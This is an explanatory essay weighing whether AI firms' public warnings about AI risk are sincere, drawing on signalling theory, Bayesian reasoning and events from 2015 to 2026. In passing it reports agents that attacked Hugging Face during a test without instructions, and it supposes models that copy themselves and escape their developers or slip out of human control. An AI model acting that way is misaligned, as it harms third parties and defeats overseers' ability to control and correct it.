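# Can technology firms' warnings about the AI they build and sell be believed?

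## What have AI firms warned about, and why is their good faith doubted?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Most of it runs on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write new text. OpenAI sells access to these models through ChatGPT, Anthropic through Claude, and Google through Gemini, which its laboratory Google DeepMind develops. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI and uses OpenAI's models in its own products. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI make rival models.

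Since 2023 the leaders of several of these firms have also said publicly that the technology could do great harm, or even wipe out humanity, yet they have kept building and selling it. Some listeners take the warnings as candour from the people who know the technology best, while others suspect a sales pitch or a bid for favourable regulation. A firm warns in good faith if it believes the warning and does not give it mainly to mislead or to gain an advantage. Its credibility is how much reason outsiders have to rely on what it says, whatever its motives. A sincere firm therefore has little credibility if nobody can check its statements, while a calculating firm may have a good deal if inspectors can check them.

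### Two warnings in May 2023

Fears about AI predate the firms that build it. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The quotation appears in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* (If Anyone Builds It), a page on the website of a book that calls for a stop to the race to superintelligence.

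Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a milder line when he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on May 16, 2023. He said AI could cause "significant harm to the world", as Zahn (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO warns Senate*. When senators pressed him for his worst fear, he mostly avoided specifics, according to SecurityWeek, though he later raised the possibility of models that copy themselves and escape from their developers' computers. *If Anyone Builds It* accuses him of saying one thing on his blog and another to Congress, where he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects and left out the threat to human existence. The charge has some force, but the possibility of models escaping and copying themselves belongs with the darker fear of 2015 rather than with that list.

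Altman was more definite about remedies. He proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). According to the hearing transcript, he told Senator Kennedy that models should have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and he called for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. He wanted this oversight to fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft (GeekWire, 2023).

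When Altman said this, OpenAI was selling products as well as doing research. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) lists ChatGPT, the speech-recognition program Whisper and the image generator DALL·E 2 among them. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, two months before the hearing. Altman told the senators that the company had delayed that release by more than six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023).

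Two weeks later he signed a much starker warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority of the same order as nuclear war and pandemics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed too. More than 350 people signed in all, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

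The statement did not call for a law, an agency or a limit, and it did not require signatories to stop doing anything. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, said the statement was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. On the day it was published, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy.

Altman's later testimony gave skeptics some grounds for doubting his good faith. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he told lawmakers that "none of this is rocket science" and that the country needed to keep doing what had worked. Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance, while acknowledging that the second hearing had a different subject. He may have used the first warning tactically, but he may also have changed his mind or been answering different questions.

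### Self-improving AI in 2026

The next large wave of warnings came in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei published a 38-page essay in January on the "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage without quick intervention. By June both OpenAI and Anthropic were writing about a specific mechanism, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little or no human involvement.

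Anthropic published the first of these warnings, *When AI builds itself*, on June 4. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. They described three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, which they thought most likely on the evidence, AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the small faults of today's models may compound from one generation to the next until people lose control of them. They added that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

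Favaro and Clark then asked for less than many headlines suggested. They wrote that the world should have the *option* to slow or pause, and that Anthropic expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could verify. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. Favaro and Clark conceded that verification would be hard, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever carries on in secret could take the lead. One laboratory could pause at once, they wrote, but this "accomplishes much less", because it would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation they thought was missing. They may well be right, but the paper therefore committed Anthropic to nothing unless its rivals slowed or paused too.

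OpenAI followed on June 8 with a more optimistic document, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which named an automated AI researcher as the first of the company's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its human staff. Daily Sabah reported this as a prediction that recursive self-improvement would arrive by that date, which is a much stronger claim. They also wrote that automating everything would be unsafe and unfulfilling, and called for an international organisation that could coordinate leading AI projects and slow frontier development when needed. Anthropic had presented the automation of AI research largely as a hazard to prepare for, whereas OpenAI presented it as a product goal that carries hazards.

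The timing of the two papers made both firms' motives easier to doubt. Within the same fortnight, both companies released their most powerful models, offered free tools to software developers and filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. Each was releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks, Daily Sabah reported. Gary Marcus, an academic and long-standing critic of AI hype who had testified beside Altman in 2023, told the newspaper that the talk of a slowdown looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing".

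### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In early September OpenAI announced that it had met an internal goal by building an "automated research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's own account, as reported by Fortune (2026). On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the most specific call to slow down that any head of a leading laboratory had made until then. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without instructions to do so. He feared that within six to twelve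 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier firm would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Second, firms in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

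Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), an analysis in the Argentine outlet Infobae, objected that the one thing Anthropic would do alone was let itself be watched, while actually slowing down always depended on somebody else. It still called the step serious. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

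Altman agreed within days and said that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that firms could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

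In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to fully reconcile with the June paper. Anthropic could want the option of a pause and still think that using it would be a mistake, but in June it had said that it expected to take part in a pause if others did.

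Others in the industry have played down such warnings, including Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed the statement. Yann LeCun, then head of Meta's AI research, declined to join his fellow Turing Award winners in signing. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" with the hidden aim of using regulation to sideline competitors, and Daily Sabah reports similar arguments from LeCun. The people who play down the danger have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that the models run on, so a slowdown would cost it money.

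### Three separate questions

Much of the dispute confuses three questions that need different evidence: whether a warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the firm acts on it.

Whether it is true depends on facts about AI, and experts are far from agreeing on the gravest risks. Veiga found no widely accepted estimate of when a catastrophe might happen and no consensus on how likely one is. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes early signs of some of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. But *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey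 cannot show that this fear is justified, but it does show that the fear is common among researchers the firms do not employ.

A chief executive's motives have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Suppose a company that sells smoke alarms tells a householder that the wiring in the house is dangerous. The company wants a sale, but that doesn't change the wiring, which an electrician can inspect. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about AI, that profiting from talk of a danger does not affect whether the danger is real. The motive does affect how much the company's word counts as evidence. If the company gives the same warning at every house, whether or not the wiring is sound, the householder learns nothing from it and has to rely on the electrician's report. Self-interest is therefore a reason to look for other evidence about AI, but not a reason to conclude that AI is safe.

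It is harder to tell whether the firms' leaders believe their own warnings. Alexander distinguishes three versions of the cynical charge. The firms may be advertising how powerful their product is, distracting the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, or seeking regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the industry instead of the public. He thinks all three are plainly false, partly because the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Altman's 2015 statements and Amodei's 2016 work on AI risk, well before Anthropic was founded, support his argument. This is decent evidence that the leaders believe their warnings, but weaker evidence of full good faith, because people who believe in a danger can still choose when and how forcefully to warn of it for their own advantage.

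Some of the sharpest critics accept that the warnings are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it "takes a back seat" to his commercial ambitions and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* grants that he has some benevolent intentions but objects that his plan would protect large, established firms from newcomers.

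Amodei's defence is that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He argues that a careful firm near the front can attract talent and customers by its conduct and so push its rivals to copy it, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He can also point to a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which he announced in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile piece. If his argument holds, a firm can consistently build AI while warning about it, and selling Claude does not by itself show that Anthropic is insincere. But an insincere firm could make the same argument, so Anthropic's conduct has to be examined in more detail.

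### The teams that outsiders watch

Outsiders don't see most of that conduct. They see the products and the published policies, and sometimes learn from an announcement or from staff that a firm has changed the teams that look for harm.

A responsible-AI team works to find and reduce harms such as bias, privacy loss and misuse in the products a firm already sells. Google's Center for Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology does this kind of work, and its head, Marian Croak, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A frontier safety team studies severe risks from the most capable models, including misuse for weapons and loss of human control. Anthropic's "frontier red team", which probes new models for dangerous abilities, is an example. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, told Daily Sabah that the real danger lies "in the present", in job losses, surveillance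 and concentrated power. Outsiders who share her view will watch responsible-AI teams most closely, while those persuaded by Amodei will watch frontier safety teams.

When a firm cuts or merges its safety teams, outsiders treat this as a sign of its priorities, because the teams cost money, compete with product groups for people and computing power, and sometimes give the firm reasons to delay a launch. A firm that meant its warnings would have reason to keep funding the teams when money or time ran short. But the sign is ambiguous, because a firm that closes a central safety team may move its members into product groups, where they could gain or lose influence, and the firm will usually describe the change as an improvement either way.

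## How could an outsider tell a sincere warning from a self-serving one?

A sincere firm and a cynical one can publish identical warnings, and either can describe closing a safety team as an improvement. To tell them apart, an outsider needs statements or actions that are more likely to come from one kind of firm than the other. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for more than fifty years, mostly in job applicants, sellers and hostile states, and much of their work also applies to AI firms.

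### When talk carries information

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and does not bind them. The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI comes close, since it did not oblige its signatories to do anything. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that the value of such talk depends on what the speaker wants. In its example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, but the employer does not. The employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job to fill. If Sally would be unhappy in the job that doesn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the employer learns nothing by asking.

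Sally can say anything without penalty in both cases. The difference is whether she wants the employer to believe her only when she is telling the truth. In the same way, an AI firm's warning is informative if the firm wants the public alarmed only when the danger is real, but not if it wants the public alarmed regardless, like the smoke-alarm company that condemns the wiring in every house.

Most real cases lie between these two. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of a speaker and a listener whose interests partly agree in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The speaker knows some quantity, the listener acts on what the speaker reports, and the action affects them both. They proved that the speaker will reveal only a range in which the quantity lies, and that the report is more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

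The following example uses invented numbers in a version of the model from *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), part of a course at MIT. Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The public takes precautions equal to its best estimate of the danger, but the firm always wants precautions 0.1 higher than the danger warrants. The firm cannot credibly report an exact figure, because the public would expect it to inflate the number. It can still credibly say whether the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The public responds to "low" with precautions of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A firm that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like precautions of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. The firm prefers to say "low" if the danger is smaller than that and "high" if it is greater.

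The alarming word covers more than twice as wide a range of danger as the reassuring one, so a firm inclined to exaggerate tells the public less when it sounds the alarm than when it says there is little to fear. The reverse is true of a firm inclined to play down the danger. If the firm's bias grows from 0.1 to 0.25, the public can learn nothing from either word.

Even a speaker who always wants the same reaction can make a useful comparison. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The customer learns nothing from praise for both goods, but the seller profits equally from either sale and so has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the customer which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, a firm that always wants attention for AI risk may still be reliable on whether its models are more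 dangerous in cyberattacks or in biology. This no longer holds if the firm benefits more from concern about one danger than the other, for instance because it also sells cyber-defence.

In theory, the public could ignore everything AI firms say, and the firms could therefore talk nonsense. Farrell and Rabin call this "babbling" and think it an absurd description of people who share a language. People start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than the theory implies.

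Some statements are also riskier to fake than others. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from uncheckable talk, where lying carries no penalty, to information that speakers can withhold but cannot falsify. A chief executive's remark on a podcast is near the first end. The same remark in the documents for a stock-market listing is further from it, because investors may sue over false statements.

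*Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes?* (2019) examined eBay listings from 2005 and 2006 in which sellers promised to donate to charity. Buyers could verify some of these promises but not others. Sellers who made unverifiable promises had lower quality ratings than those who made verifiable ones. Their listings were also less likely to sell, especially in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when charity listings of both kinds multiplied. When they did sell, they fetched higher prices. Buyers seem to have been right to prefer promises they could check. But unlike eBay buyers, who could choose another listing, people judging an AI firm's warning often have no verifiable version to turn to.

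### Acts that an opportunist would not copy

Costly acts can sometimes separate the sincere from the insincere when words cannot. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how this can work when employers cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant is. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else.

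Suppose the required level is 1.5. A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the 1 available without studying. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's assumption about educated applicants is correct, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. Any required level between 1 and 2 separates the two groups in this way. Below 1 everybody studies and above 2 nobody does, so the employer cannot tell the groups apart.

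The act must therefore burden one group more than the other. Spence calls this a critical assumption, and discussions of AI firms often overlook it. He also points out that a student need not think of education as a signal. Likewise, a firm that delays a product only because it fears harm reveals something about its motives without trying to. An act can also reveal one quality but not another. Heavy spending to stop thieves from copying a model may show only that a firm values its trade secrets.

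*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies to AI the four kinds of costly signal in Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). A firm can tie its hands with a public promise, such as a commitment to test its models, so that breaking the promise would harm the firm. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building large testing facilities. It can take on instalment costs, which continue over time, such as ongoing verification of its systems. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it may partly recover later. The paper's example is investment in models whose workings people can understand more easily.

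Their best-known corporate example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. They counted the revenue Anthropic might lose as an instalment cost, and thought the delay made its commitment to safety more credible. They were less impressed by OpenAI's publication of a "system card", a document on a model's risks and testing, alongside GPT-4. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so the comparison was awkward for her to publish.

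The Claude delay is decent evidence of what Anthropic wanted then, though outsiders could only guess at the revenue involved. The delay did not reflect a lasting rule. In the online discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, Anthropic said it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art when it was released.

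CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action that would cause the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it backed down. This is looser than Spence's condition. Even a cynical firm would gain from building a testing laboratory that cost $5 million and earned $20 million of goodwill. A promise also constrains a firm only if outsiders can tell when the firm has broken it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that firms' safety frameworks, the written policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

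An act can also become weaker evidence of sincerity as more firms do it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking at how a community uses a signal as well as what the signal literally means. A safety framework set a firm apart when few others had one. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It is hard to judge a firm's motives from a document that the law will soon require.

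### What a delay can reveal

An act is informative if a sincere firm would take it and an opportunist would not. An opportunist here is a firm that wants a reputation for safety but places no value on avoiding harm. Let *B* be the benefit a firm gets when outsiders think it safe. The act's net cost must be at most *B* for a sincere firm and more than *B* for an opportunist.

In an invented case, *B* is 10 and a firm loses 14 in revenue by delaying a product. The sincere firm values the avoided harm at 8, so its net cost is 14 − 8 = 6. The opportunist's net cost is the full 14. Only the sincere firm's net cost is below *B*, so only that firm delays, and outsiders can safely infer from the delay that it is sincere.

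If competition raises the forgone revenue to 20, the sincere firm's net cost becomes 12, which is more than the reputation is worth, so it too stops delaying. It is as concerned about harm as before, but an outsider can no longer distinguish it from the opportunist. If the delay forgoes only 9, both firms will delay, because even the opportunist gains by it. With these numbers, a delay separates the two firms only when the forgone revenue is more than 10 and no more than 18.

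Competition can also weaken the signal, because a delay prevents less harm if a rival is about to release a similar product. If it prevents none, the sincere firm would lose 14 in revenue for no benefit, so it faces the same choice as the opportunist. A firm's refusal to delay is therefore poor evidence of bad faith in a highly competitive market.

This is harder to apply to a real delay, such as the one Amodei announced in training Anthropic's next model. An outsider would need to know what the delay cost Anthropic and how much it gained in reputation, and both figures are largely guesswork. The reputation may also be worth more at some times than at others. If a coming stock-market listing raised *B* from 10 to 16, even the opportunist in the example would pay the 14.

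A firm may gain even more by being patient. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that an aggressive state could show restraint until AI gave it overwhelming power, then break its word. An AI firm that expects enormous future profits from public trust could reason in the same way. A delay that looks ruinous when judged by this year's revenue might be cheap compared with those profits.

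### Adding up the evidence

A single act rarely shows whether a firm is sincere, so an outsider has to combine several, which Bayes' rule makes possible. The outsider starts with the odds that the firm is sincere, then multiplies them by how much more likely each new piece of evidence would be from a sincere firm than from an opportunist. The following table uses invented probabilities and starts with even odds.

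| What the firm does | Probability if sincere | Probability if opportunist | Chance that it is sincere, so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Shelves a product | 0.3 | 0.05 | 89% |
| Drops a safety pledge | 0.4 | 0.8 | 79% |

The warning barely changes the odds that the firm is sincere, because most opportunists would warn too. The chance of a warning is 0.9 for a sincere firm and 0.7 for an opportunist, so the odds rise by a factor of about 1.3. Shelving a product multiplies them by 6 because, although most sincere firms wouldn't do it, opportunists would do it far less often. The dropped pledge then halves the odds.

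The more competitive pressure the firm was under, the less the dropped pledge should count against it. If competition would make a sincere firm drop the pledge with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4, the probability that the firm is sincere falls only from 89% to 87% after it drops the pledge. Outsiders who ignore competition will therefore judge firms too harshly, but if they accept it as an excuse every time, they will learn nothing from broken promises.

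The results are only as good as the guesses behind them. If the shelved product was expensive to run and unlikely to sell, an opportunist might have shelved it with probability 0.25, and the estimate after that step would be 61% instead of 89%. Someone who initially saw only a 20% chance that the firm was sincere would end the original sequence at 49%, while someone who began with even odds would end at 79%, and neither would have made a mistake. The method also assumes that each act is separate evidence. If one publicity plan produced both the warning and the shelved product, multiplying the two ratios counts the same evidence twice.

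### Whose motives, and how pure?

In these models, a firm has one mind and one fixed motive, but real firms contain researchers, sales staff, lawyers, directors and investors. A researcher may write a warning because she believes it, and an executive may approve it because he likes the publicity. Whether "the firm" means it may have no single answer, so it is more useful to ask about the people who can stop a launch. Those people can also be replaced, or their goals can change, a point Patell and Guest make about governments. A sacrifice a firm made in 2023 may have been an honest signal from leaders whose successors think otherwise. This is one reason to listen to staff, who may see disagreements that official statements leave out.

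Self-deception is harder to deal with because there is no lie to detect. The head of an AI firm has strong incentives to believe that the danger is real, that his own firm is unusually careful, and that the world is therefore safer if his firm grows. He may hold all three beliefs honestly and still have examined them less strictly than he would have examined reasons to close the company. In the example of the delay, such a leader might value the avoided harm at 8 in a calm month, then find good arguments for 2 as the launch approaches. His net cost of delaying rises from 6 to 12, so he launches, as the opportunist would, even though he would pass any test of sincerity.

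An outsider can look for judgements that the firm made before the money was at stake. If a firm writes down in advance which test result would stop a launch, its leaders have less room to talk themselves into launching later. A firm that changes its mind may have learned that the original fear was exaggerated, rather than deceived itself. But then it should be able to say what it learned, and an outsider would expect some of its discoveries to favour caution.

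Most firms place some value on avoiding harm, and none can ignore revenue. The example of the delay still tells an outsider something about firms with such mixed motives. If a firm gives up 14 of revenue for a reputation worth 10, it must value the avoided harm at 4 or more, or it would not have chosen to delay. This does not show that concern about harm was its main motive, and in this case reputation may have mattered more. A firm warns in good faith, in the sense of not warning *mainly* for advantage, if it would still have spoken had it stood to gain nothing. The best evidence of that comes from warnings that hurt the firm that gave them.

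### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

The leaders of AI firms say their fear of AI is a reason to keep building it, though others might expect a sincere firm to stop. They argue that other companies and countries will build powerful AI whether or not one firm withdraws, so withdrawing would leave the most capable systems in the hands of people who worry less. Staying near the front also lets a careful firm study the newest models, speak to governments with first-hand knowledge, and set the example on which Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends.

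Claude Mythos Preview lends the argument some support. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that the model's cyberattack capabilities were too advanced for a broad release. It gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare before less responsible actors had similar capabilities. A careless firm that developed such a model first might have given defenders no time to prepare.

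The argument for joining the race works only if the careful firm is much safer than its rivals, has a real chance of leading, and speeds up the race very little. People who use the argument seldom spell out these conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the chance of disaster is 10% if a careless firm leads and 6% if a careful one does, and that a careful firm which joins has an even chance of leading. Joining then lowers the average risk from 10% to 8%. But if another well-funded competitor makes everybody hurry, and this adds three percentage points whoever leads, the average becomes 11% and the careful firm should have stayed out.

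The main objection is that every competitor can make the same argument, regarding itself as the careful firm and the others as the reason it must continue. Together they produce the race that each cites as its excuse. The industry's history fits this pattern. Musk and Altman gave reducing AI's dangers as a reason for founding OpenAI, and staff who thought OpenAI too reckless left to found Anthropic, which added another developer to the race.

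The objection means that hearing the argument gives an outsider little evidence of whether a firm is sincere, since an opportunist would use it about as often as a sincere firm would. The argument could still be true of one firm, which may really be more careful than the rest.

How a firm deals with the rivals it fears is better evidence of its sincerity. A firm that keeps building AI only because its rivals would continue without it should want a rule that stops all firms at once, and should be able to say in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause, made in June 2026, is a first step, but a firm gives up nothing by making such an offer if it is confident that its rivals will refuse.

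## Does a firm gain by warning about its own product?

A warning that hurts the firm giving it is good evidence that the firm is sincere, so it matters whether AI firms lose or gain when they call their products dangerous. Many critics think they gain. In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has answered this kind of criticism by saying that his concerns are genuine, that people can already verify some of his claims, and that whether others prove true depends on the future, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. His reply doesn't settle much, because the claims about the future are the ones in dispute.

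### Versions of the marketing charge

Olson suspects deliberate calculation. When she wrote in April 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and she thought OpenAI probably wanted to deflect attention from its cash burn and management troubles. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a danger can be real and still help to sell the product, because the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. His argument could be right even if every executive who warns is sincere.

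Gary Marcus mainly objects to exaggerated claims about what AI can do. He has called the talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public), but in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* he also wrote that the firm's argument for slowing AI research deserved consideration. He argued that Anthropic's results showed AI had become a useful coding tool, but that a machine that could do anything a human can would require new ideas.

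Meredith Whittaker argues that the real danger lies in the present, and that talk of a future catastrophe helps the firms by drawing attention away from what they are doing now. Paris Marx, a technology critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, has made a similar argument.

Evidence against one of these charges may not weaken the others. Altman's fears in 2015 are evidence against the charge that he invented the danger to sell ChatGPT, but not against Serazio's.

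### Customers and staff

The argument that warning of a product's dangers also advertises its power is strongest when the warning is about misuse. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told CBS News that a model able to help make a biological weapon would usually do so with the same capabilities that help make vaccines. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful both to attackers and to the companies they attack. A warning about misuse therefore gives buyers information about what the product can do.

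Loss of control is much less attractive to advertise. A company that lets an AI agent run its accounts doesn't want one that resists being switched off. Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic's commercial pitch therefore combines a frightening account of AI in general with a reassuring account of its own conduct. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, describes AI's enormous risk and potential together as in some ways the company's main selling point.

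The warnings about jobs fit the marketing theory best. Amodei has said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which may alarm office workers but appeal to employers who want cheaper labour. Olson found little support for this forecast in the evidence available that spring. In a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States and Europe, 90% of businesses reported that AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. The survey cannot refute a forecast because it covers only the past, but it does show that Amodei predicted a much larger effect than most businesses had seen so far.

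Serazio's own research fits poorly with his argument. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the examples he gives, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and handles a eulogy. If fear sold chatbots to the public, firms would presumably use more of it in their paid advertising. Fear may still work on other audiences, such as corporate buyers, investors and officials.

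Admitting a weakness can also make a speaker more persuasive. Olson points to studies going back to the 1940s, which found this especially among educated or skeptical audiences. In the best known, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues played American soldiers one of two radio talks in 1945, both arguing that the war against Japan would be long. The talk that included some opposing arguments worked better on soldiers who had initially disagreed and on those who had finished high school, while the one-sided talk worked better on those who already agreed. This makes it plausible that candour about AI wins trust, but the soldiers were judging an argument about a war, not deciding whether to buy a product that might kill them. Without a direct test, the gain in sales is a reasonable guess. Such a test would offer buyers the same AI system with and without a warning of catastrophe, and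 compare how capable they thought it was and what they would pay.

The evidence on recruitment is a little more direct. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, an industry news site. He resigned in September and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His case shows that a reputation for taking danger seriously can attract staff, including people who will object publicly if they think the firm has fallen short.

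### Two models too dangerous to release

AI firms have twice drawn wide attention by holding back a language model as too dangerous for general use. OpenAI did so in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It said people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, so it published only a version about one-twelfth the size. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

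Outsiders could test the small version and read samples from the large one, but at first they could not check how dangerous the large one was. That changed within six months, when two researchers from Brown University built and published a model of similar size. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and then, in November 2019, the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Olson concludes that nothing happened except that people became more intrigued by what OpenAI was building.

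The GPT-2 warning is therefore a good example of overstating the danger, at least of that model. It is a weaker example of marketing, because OpenAI was a non-profit with no commercial language model to sell at the time. But it did need money. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The publicity may have helped, but Microsoft would have had many other reasons to invest, including what OpenAI's engineers could show it in private.

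Anthropic gave a more specific warning in April 2026. It said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems and other software, which attackers could use to shut down or take over computers. It gave access only to selected partners, including Apple and Amazon, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Olson called the evidence unsettling but thought that, without insight into the model itself, it was hard to judge how much of the warning was scaremongering.

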